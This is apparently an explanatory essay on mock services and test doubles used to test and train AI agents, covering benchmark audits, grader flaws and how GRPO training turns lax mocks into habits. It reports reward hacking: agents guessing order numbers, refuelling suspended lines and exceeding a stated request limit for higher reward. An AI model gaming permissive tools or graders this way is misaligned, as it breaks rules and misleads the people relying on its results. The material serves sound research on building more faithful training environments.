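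### What a double does better than the real service

Developers still have good reasons to use doubles instead of live services. Trenk and Bly imagine a program that sends a request to an external server and stores the reply. A few tests against the real server might be manageable, but hundreds or thousands would take hours, and some would fail at random because two tests overwrote each other's data or the network dropped a packet. Developers who see enough random failures stop taking real ones seriously. A double prevents most random failures, and when a test does fail, developers can narrow their search to the code under test.

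A better reason to use stubs is that they can produce errors on demand. A live payment service may time out only once in ten thousand calls, so a test is unlikely to trigger the timeout, but a stub can time out whenever the test needs it to. Meszaros calls stubs that inject errors or exceptions Saboteurs, and the more common stubs that inject valid values Responders. Saboteurs are meant to force a program down paths that it might otherwise never take.

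*Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A payment program may try up to three times to authorize a charge of 150, and should retry only after a timeout. The test's double throws a timeout on the first call and returns true after that, which would be much harder to arrange with a real bank. A correct program therefore makes two calls. A faulty version fails to leave its loop after the success and makes a third call, authorizing the charge again. Both versions report that the charge went through, so checking the result can't tell them apart. The test catches the faulty one because it also requires exactly two calls.

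Yuan and colleagues found that a unit test can reproduce 77% of the failures in their sample, although these had happened on large production clusters. Many of those tests have to simulate a rare event, such as a machine becoming unreachable, because a test can't wait for one to happen.

A Saboteur is still limited to the failures its author thinks of. In the payment example, the bank did nothing before the timeout, so a retry is safe. The shop's refund service can also time out after booking the refund, which makes a retry unsafe. To catch a program that retries anyway, the developer has to know that the real service can behave this way and write a double that records the refund before throwing the timeout.

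### When coding agents write the doubles

Agents now write many tests themselves, including the doubles. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) analysed 1,254,878 commits (saved sets of changes to code) from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories, all of which contained configuration files for a coding agent. It classed a commit as an agent's if the author or co-author line named one, which gave 48,563 agent commits. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of the agent commits added a double, compared with 26% of the rest.

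Part of that gap seems to arise because projects that use agents differ from those that don't. Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other contributors within the same repository. They measured the difference with Cliff's delta, where 0 means no difference and 1 means the two groups don't overlap.

| Repositories | Agents' test commits that add doubles (median) | Others' (median) | Cliff's delta |
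|---|---|---|---|
| 179 with at least 50 agent commits | 36% | 28% | 0.252 (small) |
| 282 with 10 to 49 agent commits | 27% | 24% | 0.002 (negligible) |

Agents add test doubles more often where they do much of the work, though the difference is not dramatic. The comparison group may include people who used an agent that left no trace in the commit, which would make the measured difference smaller than the real one.

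The study provides less evidence about what kind of doubles agents write. It detects doubles by searching for new identifiers that contain "mock", "stub", "fake", "spy" or "dummy", and in a hand check of 100 commits, 94 were correct. Agents had added something called a fake in 32% of the repositories, and other contributors in 57%. This difference does not establish that agents prefer crude doubles to working ones, because programmers use these words interchangeably and the figure counts a repository if the word appears even once, which favours whichever group made more commits. Hora and Robbes also did not assess the quality of the agents' doubles.

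Anecdotal evidence suggests that written instructions have some influence on whether coding agents use mocks. The developers of browser-use, a tool that lets agents operate a web browser, tell coding agents never to mock anything in tests except the language model. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits in that project that added test doubles, two of which seemed to break the rule. The home automation project Home Assistant tells agents to mock external services, and they did so in 61 of the 87 test commits they made to its main repository.

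Ning and colleagues examined the quality of test doubles written by language models and coding agents. They assembled 165 test suites for code from real Java and Python projects, adapting existing tests for Java and writing new ones for Python. They then removed the doubles and the checks on calls, and asked the models and agents to restore them. The coding agents could not read the code of the dependencies they were replacing, so they had to infer their behaviour from the program that used them and from the rest of the test. Ning and colleagues compared the generated stubs with the originals using an F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of generated stubs that match an original and the share of original stubs that the model reproduced.

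| | Java tests passed | Java stubs, F1 | Python tests passed | Python stubs, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models, average | 56.2% | 62.4 | 87.2% | 67.6 |
| Three coding agents, average | 81.0% | 68.8 | 86.0% | 49.5 |

On Python, the two groups passed almost the same share of tests, but their stubs differed widely in how well they matched the reference. The pass rate alone would not have shown this difference. The comparison is imperfect because all three agents ran on one model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, while the first row averages results from six, and because a stub can differ from the reference without being wrong. It also provides little direct evidence about mock services for training, which are much larger than the canned answers in a unit test. But some developers already generate training environments automatically, as ClawEnvKit does, and these results are a reason not to accept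 a generated mock just because the code runs.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

A unit test does not change the code it runs. If a stub accepts a refund of 400 on an order of 40, the test misses a bug in the shop's program, but a better test can still find that bug later.

Developers edit their code until the tests pass. Ning and colleagues' coding agents did the same, saving a version only once it passed every test in the suite. Extra time raised their pass rates somewhat but did not make their doubles more faithful. A human developer usually knows what the program is for, and may notice that a refund of 400 makes no sense even though the test passes. An agent in training has no such check unless the grader provides one. Training adjusts the agent over thousands of rollouts, according to the rewards it earns while working against the double. If the grader gives credit for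 a refund that the real service would have refused, the agent becomes more likely to request such refunds.

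## When a mock does not do what its description says

The refund stub does not fully reproduce the real payment service. It also contradicts its own description, which limits a refund to what the customer paid. The contradiction is much easier to check for, because checking requires only the mock's code and the text the agent reads, not an account with the payment company.

Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, ran this check on 34 tools that are supposed to change something, taken from four published benchmarks. The benchmarks were MedAgentBench, which simulates an electronic health record; τ²-bench, the customer-service suite; AgentDojo, which tests agents against attackers who plant instructions in the data the agents read; and MM-ToolSandbox, for agents that handle images as well as text. They confirmed seven defects in tools and one problem in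 a grader. These are test suites, but they can also be used for training. Fan and colleagues trained their voice agent on τ²-bench's tasks and kept its grader.

### Contracts, and six ways to break them

A tool's contract is the set of promises in its description. Because these promises are written in prose, Bellibatlu and colleagues turned each contract into a file of clauses that a program can test. Each clause drawn from a text cites the line it came from, and a validator confirms that the quoted words appear there. Besides preconditions and effects, the clauses cover which arguments should make a difference, what a call should leave unchanged, and which part of the response shows the agent that the call worked (the success signal).

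Testing a clause requires a snapshot of the environment's data before the call (pre), the arguments (args), the response (result), and a snapshot after the call (post). Each class of defect is defined by a rule about these four.

| Class | Rule | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom Effect | The result signals success, but the promised change is missing from post. | The tool reports a refund and the order table is unchanged. |
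| Unenforced Precondition | Pre and args break a stated condition, yet the result holds no error or post differs from pre. | The tool refunds an order that never arrived. |
| Ignored Argument | Calls that differ only in an argument that should matter all end in the same post. | Refunds of 10 and 40 leave the same balance. |
| Partial Effect | One call produces at least one promised change and omits at least one other. | The order shows a refund, but the item never goes back into stock as promised. |
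| Invariant Break | After a series of legal calls, a rule that should always hold is false in post. | Two permitted refunds add up to more than the customer paid. |
| Reset Leak | The snapshot after a reset differs from the initial one. | A refund from the last rollout is still in the table. |

The rule for preconditions is wider than it looks. If $P$ is the condition, a call breaks the rule when

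$$\neg P(\text{pre}, \text{args}) \;\land\; \big(\neg\,\text{error}(\text{result}) \;\lor\; \text{post} \neq \text{pre}\big),$$

so a tool that returns an error but changes the data anyway is also defective.

Bellibatlu and colleagues apply the Phantom Effect rule more narrowly, only under contracts where success means that every promised immediate effect has happened. Without this limit, a service that replies "accepted" and issues a refund overnight would count as broken.

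One call can belong to several classes. The one-line refund stub reports a refund that never happened (Phantom Effect), accepts a refund of 400 on an order that cost 40 (Unenforced Precondition), and ends in the same state whatever the amount (Ignored Argument). The fuller version with an order table fixes all three problems, but it arguably still has an Ignored Argument because it never stores the reason, which is a "short note for the records" according to the description.

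The first four classes all occur in the audited benchmarks, but the last two have not been found in any of them. Bellibatlu and colleagues settled on the six classes after finding the defects in τ²-bench and MedAgentBench, so it is unsurprising that those defects fit.

### When a simplification is benign

Every mock simplifies something, usually on purpose, so an auditor who counted each simplification as a defect would have too many to review. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a simplification as benign exactly when the agent's interface describes it, regardless of what the developer intended. A developer can therefore fix a defect equally well by changing the code or the description.

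This works well for easy cases and less well for some hard ones, two of which are in the same file of τ²-bench's airline code. The tool `cancel_reservation` cancels a booking but doesn't put the seats back on sale. The developers knew this, because the code logs "Seats release not implemented!!!" The tool that changes a passenger's flights doesn't update the flight database, and a developer left a comment about it. The agent sees neither the log nor the comment, so neither counts as disclosure. Yet the audit treats the seats as a defect and the flight database as harmless, because no text the agent reads states that the tool updates the database.

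By that reasoning the seats look harmless too, because the clause requiring their release is based on the developers' annotations, not on the tool's description. Bellibatlu and colleagues partly concede this by keeping the seats among their findings but excluding them from their headline results, which require a promise the agent can read.

A description can also be unclear about what the tool should do. In τ²-bench's telecom code, `suspend_line` requires a reason, writes it to a log and never stores it. This breaks the contract if the description implies a stored record rather than only a log entry, which the audit leaves open. The fuller refund tool's "short note for the records" is ambiguous in the same way.

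The audit's boundary between what the agent can and cannot see is also somewhat arbitrary. It counts a README file as visible and a benchmark's published paper as invisible, although an agent mid-rollout may have seen neither. The auditors checked that the agent could see the text of prompts and tool responses, but only presumed this for the other sources they counted as visible.

Anyone who wants to train agents, and not only measure them, faces a larger problem: a mock can match its description and still behave unlike the real service. Suppose the shop's developer rewrites the description of the refund stub to read "always returns success; changes nothing". The description is now accurate, but the stub is still permissive, and an agent that practises on it still never sees a refusal. A contract audit would not catch this, because it compares the mock only with its description.

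### A health record that never changes

MedAgentBench has the clearest defect. Its agents use GET requests to read patient records and POST requests to write them through FHIR, a standard for exchanging clinical data. Only the GET requests reach the simulated record system. For a POST request, the harness checks that the request is valid JSON and then returns a message containing the words "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but no code in the repository performs the write.

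MedAgentBench's developers chose to check POST requests without executing them and described this design in their paper, as Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge. But the agent's prompt covers only the syntax of the calls, and its tool schemas come from FHIR, where a POST request does write data. The defect is therefore the message the agent receives after a POST. If that message read "request checked, not executed", the missing write would be a harmless simplification.

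The grader then searches the transcript for the opening words of that message, "POST request accepted", and treats each request followed by them as evidence of a write. Bellibatlu and colleagues call this an Ungrounded Oracle, meaning a grader that decides whether something changed by reading a claim that it did. They keep it outside the six classes because the fault is in the grader. Of MedAgentBench's 300 tasks, 150 are only requests for information and 150 involve an action. The grader judges 60 of the action tasks from the transcript alone. For the other 90 it also consults the simulated record, but it never reads the write back and still judges it from the transcript.

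In the MedAgentBench paper, the 12 models' success rates on the action tasks ranged from 0% to 71.33%. The harness produced these scores without changing any patient records. This is only a limited problem, because composing the right request is most of the skill involved, and the developers describe their checks as tests of what the request contains. The audit does not claim that any published score is wrong.

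The benchmark can't test anything that happens after the write. A careful agent that orders a blood test and then looks up the order to confirm it will find nothing, even though it just received a success message. It may reasonably order the test again. An agent that trusts the message and doesn't check avoids this problem, so the environment is slightly easier for less careful agents.

Audits of graders may well miss success signals that come without a change of state. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 tasks from four families of tool-calling benchmark, including τ²-bench's retail tasks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). The causes included wrong reference answers, over-strict comparisons of state, and language-model judges that marked unfinished tasks as complete. Bellibatlu and colleagues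 checked the 27 categories published by this audit and two others, and found none for a success signal without a change of state. A missing category doesn't prove that the auditors would have overlooked an actual case, as Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also propose a benchmark that checks stored data before it gives credit. A similar check on MedAgentBench would find the missing record, but it would not help with a tool that changes the data when it should have refused to.

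### Refuelling a suspended phone line

τ²-bench's telecom domain has such a tool. `refuel_data` adds mobile data to a customer's phone line for a fee. Its docstring, the description that a Python developer writes inside a function, lists two checks: "Line status must be Active", and the customer must own the line. If a check fails, the tool should raise an error. The code for the first check is there, but somebody has commented it out, so Python skips it.

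Bellibatlu and colleagues found the fault by reading the code, then confirmed it with a checker, a program that runs the tools and tests the clauses. The checker searched the benchmark's data for a customer with a suspended line and requested 40 GB on that line. The tool added the data, created an $80 bill and reported success. This is an Unenforced Precondition. In a real system, it would mean charging a customer for data on a phone with no service.

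The defect may not affect any scores. In 1,120 of the 2,285 telecom tasks in the full generated file, the grader reads the data allowance that `refuel_data` changes, and in 15 more it reads the surrounding records (τ²-bench's paper evaluates a subset of roughly 114 tasks). Bellibatlu and colleagues call all 1,135 tasks exposed, meaning only that a wrong value could affect the verdict. All 50 airline tasks are exposed to the unreleased seats because the grader there compares a hash, a short fingerprint, of the whole database.

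They then checked whether the reference solutions ever trigger the defects, and found that none does. They replayed five solutions for each of the two tools, and no verdict changed when they repaired the tool. All 1,120 telecom solutions that refuel a line make the same call, on an active line. Cancelling a booking made during the same task would trigger the seat defect, but none of the seven airline solutions that cancel a booking does this.

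The researchers altered the 1,120 telecom reference solutions by adding a call that suspends the line just before the refuel. In a second version, they also added a call that resumes it just afterwards. For the airline tool, they added a new booking and its cancellation to each solution that could accommodate them. They ran every altered solution twice, once with the shipped tool and once with a repaired one.

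| Calls added to the reference solution | Tasks | Passes with the shipped tool | Passes with the repaired tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the line before the refuel | 1,120 | 312 | 0 |
| Suspend before, resume after | 1,120 | 1,120 | 0 |
| Make a booking, then cancel it | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row shows the fault in full. With the shipped tool, the refuel succeeds on a suspended line, the line comes back into service, and the rollout gets full reward because the final state matches what the grader expects. With the repaired tool, the refuel fails with an error, as the docstring requires. The line still comes back into service, but the data is missing, so the rollout gets no reward. The grader checks only the final state, so it can't detect that the line was suspended when the tool was called.

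In the first row, leaving the line suspended breaks other checks on the customer's phone, so 808 of the tasks fail with either tool. The second version removes that complication. In the airline row, the extra booking already makes the database differ from the reference. The grader is strict enough to fail every rollout for this with either tool, which hides the defect.

Bellibatlu and colleagues built one path for each task whose reference solution refuels a line, so the total of 1,120 was fixed before they ran anything. They say it is not a count of affected tasks. Because all the paths contain the same refuel call, they are closer to one demonstration repeated 1,120 times than to 1,120 independent results. They prove that the grader can reward the defect, but nobody has measured how often an agent refuels a suspended line when it chooses its own actions.

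### Arguments that AgentDojo drops

The audit gives a rate only for the AgentDojo benchmark. Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote contracts for all 25 AgentDojo tools whose code writes to stored data, and at least five of those tools do not do what their descriptions say.

| Tool | Promised in the description | Done by the code |
|---|---|---|
| `update_scheduled_transaction` | Changes the details the agent supplies | Can make a payment recurring but can't stop it recurring; reports an update either way |
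| `reserve_car_rental` | Books a car with a start and an end time | Stores no end time, but repeats it in the confirmation |
| `invite_user_to_slack` | Sends an invitation to an email address | Never reads the address |
| `update_user_info` | Changes a user's personal details | Skips any new value that is empty |
| `cancel_calendar_event` | Cancels an event and removes it from the calendar | Marks the event as cancelled, but both ways of listing events still return it |

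The bug in the first and fourth tools is a common slip in Python. In simplified form, the code looks like this:

```python
if recurring:
    transaction.recurring = recurring
```

The developer meant `if recurring` to check whether the agent supplied a value, but it checks whether the value is true, so the tool treats `False` the same as no value. When a customer asks the agent to stop a monthly payment and the agent makes the correct call, the tool replies that it has updated the transaction, but the payment continues every month. The correct test is `if recurring is not None`.

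`reserve_car_rental` discards the end time but still includes it in the confirmation. This is worse for an agent than a tool that only loses an argument, because an agent that checks the confirmation against its request will find that they match. The agent would have to look up the stored booking to discover the problem.

A sixth tool, `add_calendar_event_participants`, probably also fails to do what its description says. It is supposed to email the people it adds, but the function has no access to a mailbox. The auditors based this finding only on reading the code, because their checker crashed on this tool and two others. The remaining 17 tools passed. The list of 25 tools may be incomplete, because the auditors compiled it by looking for code that writes data. That search would miss any tool that claims to change something but writes nothing, which is the fault they found in MedAgentBench.

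Five in 25 is therefore a minimum for AgentDojo, and it is weak evidence about mocks in general or about how much the defects matter. None of AgentDojo's travel tasks involves renting a car, for instance. In the other three benchmarks, Bellibatlu and colleagues either began from defects they already knew about or picked some of the tools by hand. The single finding in MM-ToolSandbox, which came that way, is that the `venmo_social` tool documents a `sort_by` argument in two places but never passes it on.

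### How much the audit could have missed

Seven of the eight main findings came from manual audit and one from a simple scan of the source code. Where the checker that runs the tools could be used, it confirmed these findings and traced them to the graders. On its own, it discovered only the calendar defect, which the scan had missed, in a set of eleven AgentDojo tools that nobody had previously suspected.

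To measure what the checker overlooks, Bellibatlu and colleagues planted bugs in the real tools and counted how many it caught.

| Planted bug | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom Effect | 7 | 5 |
| Unenforced Precondition | 7 | 1 |
| Ignored Argument | 21 | 4 |
| Partial Effect | 8 | 1 |
| Invariant Break | 8 | 0 |

The checker caught 11 of the 51 planted bugs and missed 33. The other seven ended in an error or could not be tested. In 29 of the 33 misses, a clause covered the bug, but no call in a separate, fixed set of test calls made the altered tool behave differently. Some of those bugs may have been incapable of changing the tool's behavior. The method's weakness is therefore more in the choice of test calls than in the contracts. On τ²-bench, the checker couldn't grade 96 of 180 clause results for a similar reason. A pass from this checker is therefore little reason to trust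 a tool.

False alarms were rarer, though the evidence is mixed. All 25 of the checker's flags on planted bugs were correct, counting those in a small practice environment. But the auditors also prepared five harmless calls that resemble defects, and the checker flagged two of them. One set a reservation's baggage to the number of bags it already had. The other booked a hotel twice, writing the same date with and without a seconds field. In both cases an argument changed while the data stayed the same, and the checker wrongly reported that the tool had ignored the argument. Several of the AgentDojo findings are also reports of ignored arguments, so it matters that the auditors confirmed each one by reading the code.

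The contracts are also open to dispute, because someone has to decide what a docstring requires of the tool. To test how much these decisions vary, two sets of model sessions independently wrote contracts for some of the same tools, and the verdicts matched on 98 of 99 comparisons. All the sessions used one family of language models, so the result shows that similar models read docstrings in similar ways, and two human engineers might agree less.

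On 12 September 2026, Bellibatlu and colleagues sent their findings, with reproductions and repairs, to the maintainers of MedAgentBench, τ²-bench and AgentDojo. They sent the later AgentDojo findings on 24 September. MM-ToolSandbox's maintainers accept no outside reports. It is not known whether any of the maintainers have replied or accept the auditors' reading of the benchmarks' descriptions. MedAgentBench's team could defend itself by pointing out that it documented the missing writes from the start.

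### An environment that refuses when it should

Checking preconditions in a hand-written environment is not especially difficult. *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2025) describes a test suite from Apple, separate from MM-ToolSandbox, in which an agent operates a simulated phone through 34 tools. The docstring of `send_message` includes the line "ConnectionError: If cellular service is not on", and the code raises that error. The docstring of `refuel_data` has an equivalent line, but no working code implements it.

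The conditions can also depend on one another. An agent that tries to send a message without service gets an error. If it then tries to turn the service on while the phone is in low battery mode, it gets a second error and has to turn that mode off, turn the service on and try the message again. Of the suite's 1,032 scenarios, 192 involve dependencies like these. The tools also reject arguments of the wrong type.

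Lu and colleagues define milestones for each scenario and take their order into account. For example, "the agent has called `send_message` with the right arguments" must come after "cellular service is on". Graders of this kind can detect steps taken in the wrong order, which τ²-bench's telecom grader cannot. If a milestone required the line to be active before the refuel, the 1,120 altered solutions would no longer earn full reward.

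Enforcing the conditions exposed a weakness. Some models send several tool calls at once to save time, which works only if the calls don't depend on each other. When a model tried to turn on a service and use it in the same batch, the environment always made the dependent call fail. On the scenarios with dependencies, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored 69.2 and 74.5 out of 100, below the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo (82.6) and Claude 3 Sonnet (84.5). Lu and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' habit of batching calls. Those models date from 2024 and their scores are out of date, but a mock without the check would have let every batch succeed and hidden the larger models' mistake.

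ToolSandbox doesn't model authentication or compulsory confirmation, and some of its tools call live web services, so results can vary between runs. This account of ToolSandbox comes from its developers, and nobody appears to have given it the kind of contract audit that the other four benchmarks received. An audit could still find problems, since τ²-bench's description of `refuel_data` also looked sound.

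### Silent failures in tools that wrap real services

An agent connected to the real service can still receive misleading responses. A wrapper, a layer of code that turns the service's API (its interface for programs) into tools for the agent, usually sits between them, and information can be lost at each step. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for such losses in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. They define a silent failure as a call that appears to succeed but returns incomplete, altered or ambiguous information without adequately disclosing this.

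A language model compared each database's documentation with its API and wrapper, and proposed places where something might go missing. The team turned these proposals into test queries for an agent. Two team members checked 198 test cases by hand, across 15 biological and medical databases, and confirmed 91 silent failures. They traced 52 to the APIs and 25 to the wrappers. Only a few came from the agent misreading a good response.

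Some of the failures would mislead almost anyone. A search of EMDB, an archive of electron microscopy data with more than 61,000 entries, returns at most 1,000. The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, drops the genome quality scores. A ClinicalTrials.gov query about a study without posted results returns success and an empty list, while the website clearly shows that none have been posted. ChIP-Atlas, a database of protein-DNA binding, files the phosphorylated form of a protein under the unphosphorylated form, so the agent can't tell which one the data describe.

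Many of the 91 would not count as defects under Bellibatlu and colleagues' rule, because Singh and colleagues often compare a tool with the service's website rather than with the tool's own description. KEGG, a database of biological pathways, has a sequence-annotation feature on its website that its API lacks. An agent without a tool for that feature can't do a task that requires it, but no tool has misled the agent. The empty list from ClinicalTrials.gov is a better example of a misleading response, and so is a capped search if the description doesn't mention the cap.

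The individual examples are stronger evidence than the totals, because the proportions are not reliable. The team went looking for suspected failures, so 91 out of 198 is not a rate, as they acknowledge. Their paper describes the choice of the 15 databases both as random and as based on documented candidate failures. The split between APIs and wrappers is also rough. The team classifies KEGG's missing annotation feature as a gap in the wrapper, which by their definition means the API has the feature, but they also state that KEGG's API doesn't have it.

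A real service can return less information than its mock. The obvious way to mock a search over a shop's orders is to return every match. If the real service stops at the first 1,000 without warning, the mock is too permissive, and an agent that has used only the mock has never had a reason to check whether a list was complete.

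## How training turns a mock's gaps into an agent's habits

A mock that accepts bad calls does no harm until an agent learns from it. The argument that agents do learn from such gaps has four premises:

1. The mock treats a bad call like a good one.
2. The grader therefore gives both the same reward.
3. Any small advantage of the bad call, such as saving a turn, then decides which one training favours.
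4. The agent keeps the habit when it meets a service stricter than the mock.

Suppose a customer wants a refund for headphones but doesn't give the order number. A careful agent looks up the order and then calls `refund_order`. A hasty one calls `refund_order` with a plausible number it made up. The one-line stub reports success either way. If the grader checks only for that success message, both agents pass, and the hasty one finishes a turn earlier.

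How much that turn matters depends on how the training algorithm converts rewards into changes to the model.

### Eight attempts at one refund

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm for training tool-using agents. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO scores each rollout against the others in its group. In the notation of Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, a rollout with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

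$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread), and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes everything the agent wrote in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. All turns in a rollout share one advantage, so a sensible question and a pointless repeated search rise or fall together.

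Suppose an agent attempts the headphones refund eight times, looking up the order number in five attempts and guessing it in three. A completed refund earns a reward of 1, minus 0.05 if the agent used an extra turn for the lookup. The strict service rejects the guessed numbers, so those three attempts earn 0.

| | Permissive stub | Strict service |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for each of the five lookups | 0.95 | 0.95 |
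| Reward for each of the three guesses | 1.00 | 0 |
| Group mean | 0.969 | 0.594 |
| Standard deviation | 0.024 | 0.460 |
| Advantage of a lookup | −0.77 | +0.77 |
| Advantage of a guess | +1.29 | −1.29 |

The stub pushes the agent towards guessing exactly as hard as the strict service pushes it away.

The 0.05 penalty is invented, but real training setups have similar ones. EnvFactory subtracts a penalty for length, and Bao and colleagues' variant of GRPO reduces part of a turn's credit by 5% for every turn that follows it. A turn limit can unintentionally have the same effect. Bao and colleagues stopped their booking dialogues after 16 agent turns, and in one comparison of trained agents, 39% to 55% of test dialogues used all 16. An agent that close to the limit can fail the whole task by using a turn to look something up.

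### Why 0.05 pushes as hard as 0.95

When a group contains only two different rewards, the size of the gap between them cancels out. Let $k$ of the $G$ rollouts get the higher reward, and let $d$ be the gap. The higher reward lies $d(G-k)/G$ above the mean, and the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Dividing one by the other, and ignoring $\epsilon$, gives

$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

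The gap $d$ appears in neither formula, so only the proportions of the two kinds of rollout matter. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with just two rollouts, the division preserves only which reward was larger.

This magnification has caused trouble outside tool use. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained models to recommend films and considered rewarding each title by the share of people who had suggested it. In the worst case, a title that one person in 40 suggested gets the same advantage as one that all 40 suggested. One run with such rewards went badly off course, but another, with extra control over list length, trained normally. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division improved results when rewards were finely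 graded and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free.

A recognised variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares it with the original. Under Dr. GRPO, a guess gets an advantage of +0.031 with the stub and −0.594 with the strict service, which is 19 times as large in magnitude. The harm a permissive mock can do therefore depends partly on the choice of training algorithm, not only on the mock.

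If the extra turn carries no penalty, all eight rollouts on the stub earn 1.00. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. (DAPO, another variant, drops such groups.) A permissive mock alone therefore doesn't teach guessing. It removes the penalty for guessing, but the agent learns to guess only if something else makes guessing earn a higher reward.

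The tie-break matters most when the agent is already good at the task. Suppose one of the five lookup rollouts fails on the stub for an unrelated reason, such as a wrong amount, and earns 0. The standard deviation of the rewards rises from 0.024 to 0.322, and the difference in advantage between a guess and a successful lookup falls from 2.07 to 0.16. While the agent still makes many mistakes, they account for most of the differences in advantage. Once it stops making them, only the saved turn separates the rollouts' rewards, and the success rate doesn't show the shift toward guessing because guesses and lookups both succeed.

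### What the agent never practises

Training can also leave an agent worse prepared for errors without rewarding any shortcut. GRPO learns only from what the model wrote during its rollouts. If no call ever fails, no rollout contains a message such as "no delivered order with this number", and no reward depends on what the agent does after reading one. Training therefore doesn't favour looking up the right order over repeating the same call ten times or telling the customer that the money is on its way. The agent handles errors as it did before, or its error handling drifts because training on other situations changes the same model.

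A strict mock is of limited help because it refuses a call only when the agent makes a mistake. If all eight rollouts look up the order first, none of them gets a refusal. For the agent to encounter errors in that case, the environment has to produce faults that the agent didn't cause.

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on map queries and calculations in a closed sandbox until it succeeded almost every time. They then changed the environment, for example by having a tool return an error, an empty answer or an instruction to use a different tool. Agents trained with GRPO and agents trained to imitate examples both did worse after the changes, to varying degrees. This result gives only limited support to the claim that training without tool failures harms an agent's ability to recover from them, because the GRPO environment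 did return basic error codes and almost any agent does worse when its tools break. Showing such harm would require comparing the trained agent with the same model before training.

There is also evidence that an agent can get better at recovering from errors without practising it. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on misspelt requests and misleading tool lists, but never on tools that failed at runtime. The model still regained about 27% of the performance it had lost to runtime errors.

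Permissive mocks and missing error states make each other's effects worse. An agent trained on a permissive mock can learn to guess order numbers, and a strict service will reject those guesses. The agent will lose only a turn if it understands the error and looks up the order, but it may not recover if it never practised reading errors in training.

### What the model knew before training

A model trained on the documentation for many payment services has probably learned that they reject invented order numbers. It may therefore never guess one, and GRPO can't reinforce guessing if it doesn't appear in any rollout.

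This protects the agent only if guesses are extremely rare. If the model guesses in 1% of rollouts, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one guess, so training on thousands of groups would include many guesses. GRPO also reinforces each instance of a shortcut more strongly when the shortcut is rarer. On the stub, a lone guess among seven lookups gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

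Bao and colleagues give an example of training that mostly removed a good habit. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench's retail tasks with a simulated customer who answered clearly. The reward checked only the final database, not whether the customer had confirmed changes. They then tested what the agent did when the customer's "yes" to a proposed change arrived as "[inaudible]". The untrained model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time, while the trained model went ahead 78% of the time. This is a side finding from one small model, reported in an appendix, and it concerns asking a customer, not calling a tool. But the mechanism is similar to the one described in this section, because training never penalized the model for going ahead.

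Many versions of GRPO also penalise moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's choices have moved from the starting model's. If there are two possible actions and one earns $d$ more reward than the other, the optimum multiplies the better action's original odds by $e^{d/\beta}$.

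Bao and colleagues used $\beta = 0.005$. If saving a turn is worth 0.05 in reward, that setting multiplies the odds of guessing by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so a model that initially guessed 1% of the time would end up guessing more than 99% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds would rise by a factor of only 2.7, and the model would end up guessing in fewer than 3% of rollouts. These figures are the limits of unlimited training on the raw rewards, not forecasts, and dividing the rewards by their standard deviation would favour guessing further. A strong enough penalty could keep guessing rare, but the one in Bao and colleagues' experiment did not preserve the agent's habit of asking again. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removed the penalty to encourage exploration.

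### When something catches the bad call

Some simulated services reject certain bad calls. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), a language model plays the service and is told to return an error and give a reward of zero when a call is malformed, for example because a bracket is missing. But when a well-formed call has no counterpart in the reference conversation, the model is told to generate a reasonable result, so a call with an invented order number may well succeed.

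The grader can also compensate for a permissive mock. If it scores guesses 0, the advantages are the same as with the strict service, even though the stub accepted the call. If the mock keeps an order table, a grader that compares databases will usually give a wrong order number 0, as it does an excessive refund. It misses errors that leave the final state looking right, such as the lost confirmation and the suspended phone line to which Bellibatlu and colleagues added data.

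Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested how much a better grader can help. The tasks deliberately include Unenforced Preconditions, which are rules stated in the instructions but not enforced by the tools. In one task, the agent completes jobs partly by sending requests to an external service, and may send only a fixed number. The service keeps answering past that limit, so an agent that ignores the limit gets more done and earns more reward. Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the task reward alone, and separately with 1 subtracted from the reward for any rollout that broke a rule.

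| | Untrained | Task reward only | With penalty for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that exceeded the allowance | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Attempts that finished the job within the rules | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Useful work done (1 is full marks) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

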